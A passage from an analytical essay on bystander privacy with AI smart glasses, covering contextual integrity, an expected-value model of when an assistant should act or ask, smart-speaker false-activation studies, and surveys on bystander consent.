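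### If nothing is saved, is anyone harmed?

Spelled out, the reasoning for leaving the light off runs roughly as follows:

1. A camera or microphone harms a bystander only if somebody learns something about them from it, then or later.
2. Once the software has deleted the images and sound, nobody can learn anything about the bystander from them.
3. The software really does delete them and will continue to do so.
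4. Sensing without saving therefore harms no bystander.

With super sensing, people could still learn what a picture showed after it was deleted, contrary to the claim that nobody can. The software could delete the picture of Ruth and her untouched champagne but keep the sentence "Ruth drank only water", and anyone who reads it learns the same thing. Biometric Update lists conversations, personal relationships and daily routines among the things that such extracted data could describe. Text is also easy to search and takes up little storage. At 200 characters each, descriptions of all 1,440 images would take up less space than a typical 12-megapixel photo.

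A designer could reply that software can drop every sentence that reveals something about a bystander and keep those that don't, such as "Keys on the hall table." The argument would then hold for reminders about keys and groceries, but this approach would work much less well for a wearer who wants to remember who said what at the party. Leaving out names would not help much either, since a note about "the guest drinking water" would still identify Ruth if she was the only one.

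Bystanders also cannot check that deletion happens, because glasses that delete every frame look the same as glasses that keep them all. But people rely on promises they cannot check whenever they use a bank or a phone, and experts can do some of the checking for them. NameTag partly supports this argument. Outside researchers found the code and published what it could do, but by then it had apparently been in the app for about five months. They could examine it because the app runs on people's own phones, but they have no such access to Meta's servers.

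An accurate promise can become outdated when software changes. Someone who learned in 2023 that the light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses came on whenever the camera was in use would be wrong about newer models. An update that added super sensing to existing glasses would be even harder to notice because the glasses would look the same. A possible future change does not harm anyone now, though, and updates can also help bystanders. The doubts about checking and updates give Ruth a good reason not to rely on deletion, but they do not show that deletion fails.

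Two cases seem to challenge the claim that a camera does harm only if somebody learns something. People who think a camera is on may speak less freely, but that harm comes from their belief and could occur with the glasses switched off. The second case, a man who looks through a bathroom keyhole and instantly forgets what he saw, is harder to reconcile with the claim. Most of us would say he wronged the person inside, even though no information survives.

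Being seen by a person is different from appearing in a frame that software deletes before anyone sees it. Some cars use cameras to detect pedestrians and brake for them, and few pedestrians feel wronged. This distinction seems right for smart glasses if the frame never leaves them and no description of it is kept. The frame may still prompt the glasses to offer a photo, but then the problem is the photo.

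The best defence of super sensing compares the glasses with the wearer's own eyes and memory. Any guest may notice Ruth's glass of water, remember it and mention it to a friend, and nobody thinks Ruth should have to consent to being remembered. Software that deletes the picture within seconds seems less likely than the average guest to reveal what she was drinking.

This is true of the picture, but the comparison is weaker for the text. Human memory fades and people know that it is unreliable, so a friend who hears about the water can doubt the story. Ruth can also see who is looking at her and lower her voice. No company can search the memories of all the diners in a city, but one that received text from many pairs of glasses could, in principle, work out which evenings the waiter works and when he seemed unwell.

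The comparison is most persuasive when the wearer's memory is failing, because the text then gives them what the other guests already have. But those guests keep their memories to themselves unless they choose to talk, so by the same standard the text should stay on the wearer's phone.

### The norms of a dinner table

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is mainly concerned with who receives information and on what terms. She set it out in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). The theory defines privacy as information flowing in the way that the norms of its setting allow, rather than as secrecy or control over every fact about oneself. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy, even though the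 fact is the same and the patient disclosed it to the doctor willingly.

Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidence between friends, a sale or a legal duty. A change in any of these five factors can break a norm.

Ruth, for example, let the people at her table see her glass of water, and they may mention it with the tact that friends expect of each other. With super sensing, the same fact could reach a company under terms she has never read, which might one day allow it to be used to train an AI model. Everyone in the restaurant could see the glass, but that does not justify sharing the fact with a company that was not there.

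A camera can also pass the same test. Suppose a blind guest's glasses say quietly that the cake has arrived and the friend is laughing, then delete the image and the words. If the analysis stays on the glasses or the phone, the information goes only to the blind guest, who learns what the others at the table can already see. Few people would think this breaks a norm of birthday parties, even if the camera was on for as long as in Ruth's case.

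The theory is less helpful where norms are unsettled. Photographing one's dinner would have seemed eccentric twenty years ago, and now it is ordinary. If enough people wear camera glasses, guests may come to expect them, and a theory based on existing norms might then justify whatever the makers had made normal. Nissenbaum anticipates this problem and does not accept a practice merely because people are used to it. In her account, a break with established norms counts against a new practice, but its defenders can still justify it by showing that it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

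People go to a birthday dinner to enjoy one another's company. An assistant that saves the wearer from fiddling with a phone while the candles are lit helps a little with that. A running description of what everyone said and drank is much harder to justify that way, because guests who knew about it would probably talk less.

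## How often an assistant would record by mistake

So far, the assistant at the birthday dinner has correctly inferred what the wearer wants and correctly interpreted the answer. It will sometimes get these wrong, which can lead to mistaken capture, meaning capture that the wearer did not intend. The software may wrongly infer that the wearer wants a photo and, if its designers let it act without confirmation, take one. It may mistake ordinary conversation for a command. It may interpret a nod or a lingering gaze as a yes when the wearer was only following a story. It may also take a yes meant for a waiter offering coffee as the answer to its own question about a photo.

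A photo counts as a mistaken capture only if the wearer didn't want it, so a deliberate photo doesn't count even when a guest who avoids cameras objects to it. The difference can matter to the guest, although the picture looks the same either way, because the wearer knows about a deliberate photo and can delete it if asked, while an accidental one may sit in the gallery for weeks before anybody notices it.

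### Act, ask or stay silent

LookOut, a 1990s add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook, is a useful model for such guesses. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes how it worked. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, based on patterns learned from about 1,000 earlier messages. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, offered help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment without asking.

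Horvitz considers four outcomes: the software acts or doesn't, and the user wanted the action or didn't. Each outcome has some value to the user. An option's expected value is its average value over many similar occasions, calculated by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The software should choose the option with the highest expected value. It can also ask the user, which is usually a little worse than doing what the user wants, because the question takes time, but much better than doing something the user doesn't want.

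For a photo assistant, four quantities are enough. Let p be the probability that the wearer wants the photo, B the benefit of a wanted photo, C the cost of an unwanted one and q the cost of a prompt. If staying silent counts as zero, the other two options have these values:

- Acting without asking is worth pB − (1 − p)C.
- Asking first is worth pB − q, because the wearer gets the photo only if they want it but has to deal with the prompt either way.

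Acting is therefore better than staying silent when p > C/(B + C), and asking is better than staying silent when p > q/B. Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)C > q, that is, when the expected harm of an unwanted photo is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose a wanted photo is worth 1, an unwanted one −4 and a prompt −0.1, and let p be the probability that the user wants the photo. If the assistant can only take the photo or stay silent, it should take the photo when p is above 0.8. If it can also ask, it should stay silent when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.975, and take the photo without asking only when p is above 0.975. These numbers are invented, but asking will be the best choice over most of the range whenever prompts are a minor annoyance and mistakes do much more harm.

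If the wearer tires of prompts and q rises to 0.5, asking is best only between 0.5 and 0.875. The other values also depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should then be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which is a reason to act sooner.

When the user ignored a question from LookOut, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It treated silence as a no, which would be the safer rule for photos too.

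### The people in the frame

Horvitz's account counts only what the user gains or loses. This is reasonable for a calendar window that only the user sees, but a photo can also harm the people in it. Let s be the chance that someone in view objects to the photo, and k the harm if they do. Asking is then worth p(B − sk) − q.

With s = 0.3 and k = 5, the expected harm to the people in view is 1.5, which is more than the wearer's benefit of 1. Even if the software is certain that the wearer wants the photo, asking the wearer has an expected value of −0.6. Better context inference can't change this, because p describes only what the wearer wants, and the wearer's yes doesn't change whether the people in view object.

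Even if each of the four people in the frame at the birthday party independently had only about an 8.5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would object would be about 30%.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If s is only 0.05, the photo is easily worth offering, and the value of p above which asking is better than staying silent rises only from 0.1 to about 0.13. The formula also leaves out other people's pleasure in the picture. If the friend whose birthday it is values it at 1, as the wearer does, the assistant should ask once p exceeds 0.2, even with s = 0.3.

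Wearers sometimes consider other people when they answer a suggestion. A wearer who knows that a guest hates cameras may refuse a photo for that guest's sake, so the photos that wearers accept should draw fewer objections than the ones the assistant proposes. This works well among friends, but the wearer knows much less about what a waiter or a child's parents would want.

A designer who considers only the burden on the wearer can make things worse for bystanders by making mistakes easier to undo. Suppose one tap deletes an unwanted photo, so that C falls from 4 to 0.5. The designer would then have the assistant take photos without asking whenever p exceeds 0.8, instead of 0.975. Near that threshold, one in five of the photos would be a mistake, and the people in them would depend on the wearer to notice and delete them.

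### A day of small decisions

Even very accurate software will make mistakes if it makes enough decisions. An assistant that decided every ten seconds whether the moment is worth a photo would make 5,760 decisions over 16 waking hours. Meta's super sensing prototype reportedly works faster than that.

If the wearer would want a photo at ten of these moments and the software finds 90% of them, it takes nine wanted photos. If it also raises a false alarm at 0.1% of the other 5,750 moments, it takes about six unwanted photos, so roughly two in five of the day's photos are mistakes.

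Software that is right about 99.9% of unwanted moments would still make more errors than most people would expect, because unwanted moments outnumber wanted ones by 575 to one. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software would take nearly 60 mistaken photos along with the nine wanted ones. To make only one mistake a day, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.02%.

On these figures, when the software detects a suitable moment, the wearer wants a photo about 61% of the time, which is well inside the range where asking is best. With the earlier values, taking a photo at every detection without asking would leave the wearer 14 points worse off over the day, because the harm from unwanted photos far outweighs the benefit of wanted ones. Asking each time would leave the wearer 7.5 points better off with the same detector.

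Real errors would be less evenly spread than this. If a candlelit table triggers a mistaken offer, it will probably trigger another ten seconds later, so designers could prevent many repeats by making the assistant wait after each offer. Some bystanders would also be affected more than others. A waiter who carries cakes to tables every evening would often be near a scene that looks like a celebration, and so might appear in more mistaken photos than someone who works at a quiet desk.

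### What smart speakers misheard

The best measurements of a similar problem come from smart speakers. They listen for a wake word such as "Alexa" and send sound to a company's server once they detect it, so a phrase that sounds similar can make them capture a private conversation.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber. They played television shows, news and collections of recorded speech through a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each device to log when its indicator came on. They played every 24-hour sample twice, replayed each suspicious passage ten times and checked that nobody had actually said the wake word or a related one. One sample came from real dinner parties, each with four people in a private home. The counts for the seven speakers with English wake words were:

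| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio | Of these, in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | 198 | 1 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 1 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 3 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 10 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 0 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 1 |

At these rates, a two-hour dinner would produce slightly less than one accidental trigger on average for "Amazon", and about one every twelve dinners for "Alexa". The counts are small, but they suggest that an average over all kinds of audio can poorly predict the rate in a particular setting. Google's speaker did well overall, but almost a third of its errors came from the dinner parties.

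Most triggers were words that sounded like the wake word. "A lesson" set off "Alexa", and "OK, cool" set off Google's speaker. Six hours of noise without speech or music set off nothing, so in a restaurant, conversation is more likely than the clatter of plates to set off an assistant by mistake.

The companies had already added a second check, in which a larger speech recogniser on the server checks the audio again for the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues found that for many wake words, this check also wrongly accepted about half of the accidental triggers. Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197. Amazon's server received one or two seconds of sound even when it rejected a trigger, and could easily receive ten seconds or more when it accepted one.

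The first-generation Amazon Echo that the researchers took apart gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1, which isn't necessarily a probability. It normally responded to scores above 0.57, but lowered that threshold to 0.43 while playing music or during a call. The designers had presumably decided that wearying the user with missed commands was worse than a few extra false triggers. Those false triggers would also affect guests in the room.

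In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix shows to smart speakers in the United States and Britain, twice in each country. They used a camera to see when each device lit up, and compared this with network traffic and the companies' logs. The speakers activated by accident up to 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words. Most activations were short, but on some devices 10% lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to pick up a sensitive remark.

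The two studies disagree about Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 separate accidental activations in their American tests, close to the highest figure for any device, 54. Schönherr and colleagues counted only nine, in more than twice as many hours of audio. They kept only triggers that happened again on replay, which may explain part of the gap, since most of the activations that Dubois and colleagues saw occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Intermittent errors like these are hard for a maker to find and fix.

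Both studies date from 2020 and relied largely on recordings played to a stationary device. Today's speech recognition is probably better. Glasses also have microphones close to the wearer's mouth, which should make the wearer's voice easier to tell from others. But people wear them in crowds and on trains, where there is much more speech to mishear.

Apple and Google have both agreed to settle lawsuits over mistaken activations of their assistants. In 2025, a judge approved a $95 million settlement over unintended Siri activations between 2014 and 2024, Courthouse News reported. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million after users complained that its assistant had misheard them and that they then received targeted advertising, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing.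 *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) gives October 1, 2026 as the date of the final approval hearing.

Neither sum measures how often the assistants recorded by mistake. The Apple settlement covered people who owned or had bought a Siri device, so a dinner guest who had never owned one could not claim, even if the host's phone had recorded them.

Some newer devices respond to conversation without waiting for a wake word. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations*, reports that Amazon's Bee wearables will make shopping suggestions based on products people mention in everyday talk, for users who opt in and subscribe. To find the errors in such a feature, researchers would have to ask users which suggestions made sense, as they would with an assistant that offers photos, because an activation without a wake word doesn't by itself indicate an error.

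### Four mishearings in a row

In 2018, an Amazon Echo in the Portland, Oregon, area recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. The employee called and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. According to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*, the employee also sent the couple the sound file, which convinced them it had really happened.

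*Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* (Pullen, 2018) reproduces in full Amazon's explanation, which describes four separate errors by the Echo. The device first mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa". It then mistook more of the conversation for a request to send a message and asked aloud, "To whom?" It took something in the background conversation for a name in the couple's contact list, repeated the name and asked whether it was right. Finally, it heard "right" in what the couple said next.

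Amazon called the case "very, very rare", and it probably was. But Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa by 2019, so an accident that affects one device in 100 million each year would still happen about once a year. The earlier of the four errors also made the later ones more likely, because once the Echo had misheard a request to send a message, it treated whatever the couple said as an answer to its questions.

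The device asked for confirmation, but the couple evidently didn't realise it was talking to them. Smart glasses speak directly into the wearer's ear, so the wearer is much more likely to hear the question. But the glasses could still mistake part of a conversation for an answer, because people say "right" and "yes" to one another as readily as they nod. Sensible Agent requires a long look at a button, which should reduce accidental gaze selections, but the same safeguard wouldn't work for nods because people don't hold them for that long.

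The earlier calculation assumed that the software always interprets the answer correctly. Suppose instead that 5% of the time it registers a yes when the wearer doesn't want the photo. With the same values as before and no harm to bystanders, asking is better than staying silent only when p exceeds 0.25, compared with 0.1 for error-free software. In the 16-hour example, the six or so false alarms a day would produce a mistaken photo about twice a week. This is far fewer than six a day, but a wearer who believes the glasses never take photos without permission will have no reason to check for mistaken ones.

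A 5% error rate would be more serious for messages than for photos because the wearer may be unable to take a message back. The assistant could reasonably accept a nod for a photo that stays on the glasses but require a tap on the frame before sending anything. In Horvitz's terms, C is higher for a message, which justifies a more burdensome way of asking for confirmation.

### Tying capture to a deliberate gesture

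A more drastic remedy is to stop guessing when the wearer wants a photo. *Gaze Archive* (Ren and Lu, 2025) presents a memory aid for smart glasses that saves something only when the wearer double-taps a ring on their finger. An eye tracker then determines which part of the scene to keep.

Ren and Lu had two reasons for not letting gaze trigger the camera. People look at things all the time without wanting anything to happen, so a camera that treats looking as a command can record by mistake. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem. Other researchers have used brain activity or skin response to detect emotional moments and record them automatically, but these methods can miss moments the wearer wanted and keep ones they didn't.

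After the double tap, the software draws a box around the point where the wearer is looking, covering about 17 degrees of the field of view, roughly the area people see in detail. An AI model enlarges the box if it cuts through an object the wearer probably wants to remember, then writes a description of the contents. The system stores the text with the time and location, and can also keep the cropped picture or a low-quality copy of the whole scene.

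At the birthday table, a crop around the cake might leave out the guest on the friend's left and the child behind. It may not protect them if the system also keeps a summary of the background or a blurry copy of the full image, because either could include them again. In tests that stored only text, adding background summaries nearly doubled the storage and barely improved the answers. A developer could therefore omit the summaries with little effect on the answers, although they did help the software find the right entry among 1,000 when it also used time and place.

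In the laboratory, 16 people used both Gaze Archive and a phone to save details from pictures on a large screen while listening to an audio clip. Saving a detail took an average of 2.38 seconds with the glasses and 7.57 seconds with the phone, which participants had to pick up from a table. All 16 preferred the glasses. Three of them also tried the system in a bookshop for ten minutes and made 26 records, which took up 5.36 megabytes. A chest camera recorded the whole visit, including anything other customers did in front of it, and produced more than 1,000 megabytes.

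These results are a good reason to prefer deliberate capture to continuous recording, at least for someone browsing in a shop. They don't show how often a wearer would double-tap by accident. The laboratory test used an on-screen cue to prompt participants to save something, so it measured how quickly they could record what they wanted and did not count unwanted records.

The tests of Sensible Agent and OmniActions also don't show how often an assistant would record by mistake, because neither required the software to choose when to act over a full day of wear. The companies that sell smart glasses may have better data, such as how often wearers delete a photo within seconds of taking it, but these studies provide no figure to replace the invented 0.1%.

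Requiring a double tap also loses much of the appeal of suggestions, because the wearer has to notice the moment and decide to keep it. Gaze Archive would not help someone who was too busy singing to think of taking a photo. This seems a small loss for ordinary snapshots, since people already photograph things like birthday cakes without being reminded. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the assistant suggest a photo but take it only if the wearer double taps.

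None of this makes the photo more welcome to the people in it. The gesture brings p close to 1 but doesn't change s or k. It is also harder to see than a raised phone. On a five-point scale of social obtrusiveness, participants rated Gaze Archive 1.13 and the phone 3.69. Ren and Lu count this as an advantage, but one participant worried that such discreet photography "may lead to misuse", and two others were uneasy about wearers recording them without their consent.

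## Whether bystanders can consent

A double tap shows that the wearer wants a photo, but the people in it may not want to be photographed, and nobody has asked them. Consent can make the difference between borrowing a bicycle and stealing it, but only if it is valid. The person has to know what is about to happen, understand what it involves, have a real choice, be capable of choosing, and be able to change their mind later.

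### Five conditions at the birthday dinner

Bystanders cannot consent to being recorded if they don't know it is happening. According to PPC Land (2026), Hamburg's data protection authority issued a September report on Ray-Ban Meta glasses that relied on a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court about body cameras on Swedish public transport. Under that ruling, people must learn the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the moment the camera collects their data. The authority concluded that a dim light doesn't tell them enough. Wearers would have to announce that they are recording, wear a visible sign, or otherwise make sure people know.

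Glasses that suggest photos are sensing before they make a suggestion. If they offer to photograph a cake when it arrives at the table, a warning given with that offer is too late for bystanders to consent to the earlier sensing. The wearer would have to warn them on sitting down.

Suppose the wearer asks before taking pictures at a friend's birthday dinner, and the friend answers, "Lovely, take lots." The friend has agreed to some pictures, probably the kind friends share afterwards, but not to a written description on a company's server, which nobody mentioned. The Hamburg authority thinks bystanders would need to understand that their data may go to Meta AI and, if the wearer has left AI training on, be used to develop Meta's models. Few wearers could explain this accurately over dinner. They accepted it as part of general terms, and G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses*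 (2026), a summary of regulators' positions, questions how good even the wearer's consent is when it is bundled this way.

The waiter may know about the glasses and understand what they do, yet still have no real choice, because refusing means correcting a customer. The G7 summary cites advice from the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection, that employees who decline to take part in programmes with wearable devices should not suffer for it. This helps if the employer hands out the glasses, but not if a customer walks in wearing a pair, although a restaurant could let its staff ask customers to take them off. The guest who avoids cameras is under similar but milder pressure, because objecting means making a fuss at someone else's birthday. The wearer can therefore infer very little from that guest's silence.

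The child at the next table can't consent, and nobody has asked the parents, who could consent on the child's behalf. European law lets children consent to online services' use of their data from an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. EDPB (2026), the minutes of a June meeting of the EU's privacy regulators, mentions national proposals to change that age. But the rule covers services that children sign up to, so it doesn't apply to a child who is recorded by someone else's glasses. Adults can lack capacity too. A guest who is drunk may agree to a video that they would have refused when sober.

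While the picture exists only on the glasses, a guest can easily withdraw consent by asking the wearer to delete it. Once the wearer has sent it to the absent friend, the friend has to delete it too. If the material has gone to Meta, even a helpful wearer may miss a copy. The Hamburg investigators found that deleting the chat history in Meta's app left the same queries in a separate voice log, under a different menu. Bystanders can also object to Meta directly, but the authority found this procedure much more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out, and an objection doesn't apply to data already used.

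The birthday friend could meet all five conditions if the wearer explained the glasses before the meal and the glasses stored little data. The other guests could too, especially if the wearer asked them in private. Even with an explanation, the waiter would not have a free choice, and the child would be too young to consent.

### Does going out in public imply consent?

Many people would say that asking bystanders for consent is unnecessary, because anyone who goes out has already agreed to be seen. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014) interviewed 31 café customers in Seattle in 2013, when Google Glass was new, about a pair of glasses with a dummy camera that a researcher was wearing nearby. Some of them took this view. "I am consciously sharing just by being present," one man said, according to the interviewer's notes. He said that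 if he didn't want people to see him, he would lock himself up and never go out.

Written out as an argument, his view would be something like this:

1. People who enter a public place know that others may see, hear and photograph them there.
2. They could have stayed away.
3. Anyone who knowingly and freely enters a place consents to what they know happens there.
4. What smart glasses do is no different in kind from seeing, hearing and photographing.
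5. Bystanders in public places have therefore consented to smart glasses.

The claim about knowledge is true of phones and security cameras, which several customers mentioned unprompted, but less true of glasses. Eleven of the 31 had not particularly noticed the pair in front of them, although the researchers mostly approached people who seemed to have seen it, and it was far more conspicuous than anything on sale today. One man expected people to become aware once such glasses were popular. He may well be right about the camera, but people will probably take longer to learn that some glasses could keep a written account of the evening.

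Bystanders also cannot simply stay away from places where they might be recorded. A customer can skip a restaurant, but a waiter has to work there, and most people have to take buses, buy food and sit in hospital waiting rooms. If camera glasses become common, people will be able to avoid them only by staying at home and having no visitors, so they will have no more real choice about being recorded than the waiter does.

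Someone who goes out knowing they might be recorded has not thereby consented to it. Cyclists know that some drivers pass too close, but they don't consent to being hit. An IT manager in one of the Seattle cafés said she was fully aware of being photographed all the time, but she didn't sound pleased about it.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that smart glasses do nothing different in kind, because recording and identifying people go beyond seeing them. A diner who sits by the window accepts that passers-by will glance in, but will object if one of them stops and films the whole meal, even though all of it was visible from the street. A searchable record also lets someone who wasn't there find that meal years later. Identification adds a further risk. A woman who has left a violent partner may not mind fifty strangers seeing her in a café, because none of them knows who she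 is. One of the Seattle customers, who worked in social services, was worried about such people being identified online.

Under French law, people don't give up their privacy by going out. *Smart glasses* (2026), a warning from CNIL, the country's data protection regulator, notes that the Civil Code protects privacy in public places as well as private ones.

Part of the argument holds, because people do consent without words. When someone raises a phone at a friend's birthday and the friend leans in and grins, nobody needs to ask. But the friend is responding to the phone and could have turned away from it. If the camera is in smart glasses, the friend may be grinning only at the cake, so the grin is weaker evidence of consent.

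### Photos that nobody asks about

A defender of the glasses could give up on implied consent and argue that consent is the wrong standard. A tourist who photographs a busy square cannot ask a hundred strangers first. Someone who films a police officer hitting a protester should not have to ask the officer. Requiring permission from every recognisable person would end ordinary photography, with phones as much as with glasses.

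Some official advice comes close to such a rule. UODO's *Smart glasses*, a leaflet from Poland's regulator, tells wearers to get people's consent before recording or publishing anything that involves them. It also tells wearers to be as careful as they would be with a camera or phone, although people rarely ask everyone in a public square for permission before using either.

The defender is right that many photos are fine without consent, but that doesn't settle which ones. Ordinary photography has limits that give bystanders some of the protection that consent would. People can see the camera, the photographer usually needs only a moment, and anyone who minds can turn away. Strangers also tend to be in the background. Many of the Seattle customers said that whether they would want to be asked depended on whether they were the focus of the recording.

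An assistant that senses throughout a dinner lacks most of these limits. Strangers appear in a tourist's picture by accident, but context inference uses the people in view as evidence of what is happening, as when the software infers a birthday from the guests' singing.

Expectations change, and regulators can be too strict. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* (2026), by the law firm Noerr, recalls that German authorities once thought the law required Google to blur buildings on Street View. Hamburg's authority has now ended the automatic blurring. Worries about camera glasses may also come to seem excessive. But the front of a house reveals much less than two hours of conversation, so Street View is weak evidence of how much recording of themselves people will accept.

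Asking is also much easier at a dinner table than in a public square. "These have a camera, shall I leave it off tonight?" takes a few seconds, and a guest who dislikes the camera only has to say "yes, please". For strangers, the French regulator's advice is more practical than the Polish leaflet's. The regulator asks wearers to tell people nearby when they are using the glasses, and to get everyone's consent before using the pictures, for example on social media. A tourist can follow the second part by not posting close-ups of strangers.

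### What people say they want

Most of the café customers in Seattle were indifferent to the glasses (16 of 31) or reacted negatively (12), and only one reacted positively. Some had more than one reaction. Yet 17 wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, and only seven said they didn't want this or didn't care. The other seven gave no clear answer or weren't asked. At least five people who wanted to be asked had therefore expressed no dislike of the glasses. Some wanted to be asked but thought it impractical, or doubted that anyone would respect their wishes. Denning and colleagues treat these counts as a rough guide. They left out customers who were deep in conversation, whom a microphone may have affected most.

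A much larger French survey points the same way. Potéreau and Gouttefangeas (2026), in *Les Français et les lunettes connectées*, report answers from 2,128 adults, chosen to represent the French population, whom the polling firm Toluna Harris Interactive questioned online in January 2026 on behalf of the regulator:

- 86% would be bothered if someone photographed or filmed them with smart glasses without telling them, and 57% were certain of it.
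- 91% would want to know when a wearer takes a photo or films.
- 81% thought the risk of being photographed without consent was higher with smart glasses than with a smartphone.
- 57% put photos without consent among their two biggest worries, from a list of six. Deepfakes came next with 37%.

Respondents agreed less on how wearers should tell them. Of those who wanted to know, 29% preferred a light, 26% a combination of signals, 23% a notification on their phone and 18% a sound.

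The figures are high partly because the questions ask about secret filming, which most people would tell a pollster they object to. Before raising the subject, the pollsters asked everyone who had heard of smart glasses what came to mind, and only 2% mentioned privacy or intrusion. Respondents weren't hostile to the product either, since 78% agreed that it could help some people with disabilities and 36% wanted a pair. Wanting to know about a photo is also a weaker demand than wanting a veto over it, so the survey shows broad support for the first condition of consent but provides little evidence about the others.

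In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked both wearers and bystanders about consent. In their first study, 232 wearers and 293 bystanders in mainland China each read six short scenes in which somebody records with camera glasses: on a street with travel companions, in a shopping mall, in a meeting with colleagues, at a hospital, at a private party with friends and in a gym. Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses, and the rest were potential buyers.

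The wearers found recording reasonable, on average, in every scene. Their ratings ranged from 5.92 on a seven-point scale for the street to 4.17 for the gym, just above the midpoint. Bystanders rated their own concern at 5.07 on average, while wearers rated their concern about affecting bystanders at 4.59. Bystanders worried most about the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26), but the two groups were furthest apart at the private party, by 0.79 points. The party is the scene most like the birthday dinner, so a wearer may be wrong more often in assuming that friends won't mind than in worrying about strangers.

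Wang and colleagues also asked about five kinds of information, such as the purpose of a recording and how long the wearer will keep it, and five protections, such as automatic deletion. Bystanders rated how much they wanted each, and wearers rated how willing they were to provide it. Over all six scenes, the two groups differed significantly on two of the ten items. Bystanders wanted more on data sharing than wearers would give, and more often expected wearers to get consent before recording. In the gym, these gaps grew to 1.04 and 0.81 points, and bystanders also wanted clearly more notice and more information about what was being recorded.

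The paper presents this as a systematic conflict between the two groups, which seems too strong. The groups did not differ significantly overall on the other eight items, and the difference disappeared when the researchers averaged each person's answers on information and on protections. The wearers seem fairly willing to tell bystanders what they are doing, but less willing to let bystanders decide. The disagreement is narrow but important, because prior consent is the item that would let a bystander stop the recording.

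In the gym, the hospital and three of the other scenes, roughly 85% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something to defend themselves, compared with 65% in the meeting room. The most common response was to avoid the camera, chosen by 52% to 80% depending on the scene. Only 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop, so many wearers would never find out that somebody had objected. The lower figure for the meeting room could mean that people expect someone to document a meeting, or that they are reluctant to challenge a colleague, in which case the waiter would be even more reluctant to object.

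The direction of these findings probably holds across countries. People in Seattle cafés, a national sample in France and mostly well-educated respondents in China all wanted more notice or more say than camera glasses give them, in studies spanning 13 years. The sizes of the gaps between wearers and bystanders are less certain to hold. Wang and colleagues warn that privacy norms and regulation differ between China and Western countries, and suggest that their respondents may see privacy more as something people work out within their relationships. If so, Chinese norms could partly explain the large gap at the private party. The French survey can't be used to check this because it didn't compare wearers with bystanders.

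A further problem, unrelated to China, is that the researchers recruited bystanders through university mailing lists but wearers through smart-glasses fan groups and brand communities. Part of the gap between the two groups may exist because the wearers were enthusiasts, and that part would shrink if ordinary people began to buy the glasses. The gap might also grow, because wearers who knew the product better were less concerned about bystanders, while bystanders' own concern stayed high. All these studies also rely on what people said they would want or do. Someone who ticks "ask the wearer to stop" on a form may well just try to avoid the camera in practice.

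### Ways to say no

If wearers can't ask everyone, perhaps bystanders could tell the glasses. In their second study, Wang and colleagues had 20 people judge twelve protections, including four that let bystanders express a refusal. The participants worked in ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer who specialised in how people use technology and someone who used camera glasses. In sessions of about two hours, they rated every protection for effectiveness, convenience, trust and social acceptability, and then ranked them for different places. The researchers found a different trade-off in each of the four groups of protections:

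| Group | Protections | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from the glasses | Ring of lights, sounds, outward-facing display, wireless notice to nearby phones | Visibility or disruption: a signal that nobody can miss also interrupts everybody |
| Refusals by bystanders | Hand gestures, worn markers, wireless preferences, permission requests by phone | Empowerment or burden: bystanders get a say but have to do the work |
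| Automatic limits | Blurred faces, a camera that shuts off in sensitive places | Protection or agency: the wearer loses control, sometimes for no good reason |
| Tracing afterwards | Watermarks that identify the device, alerts when a person's face appears online | Accountability or exposure: wearers must register their names, or bystanders their faces |

None of the 20 people who took part did so as a bystander, which may have affected the results. One researcher thought that among friends "filming is no big deal", but the first study had found the widest gap in concern at the party.

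Gestures seem the simplest way to refuse. In the version that the pairs considered, an open palm means stop and a thumbs-up means yes. But the camera has to be on to detect the palm, so the gesture can prevent capture but not sensing. The glasses could also easily mistake a guest's thumbs-up for the cake as consent to a photo, or a wave to a friend as a refusal. No glasses user picked gestures for public places, and one objected that the method transfers the burden "to the victim".

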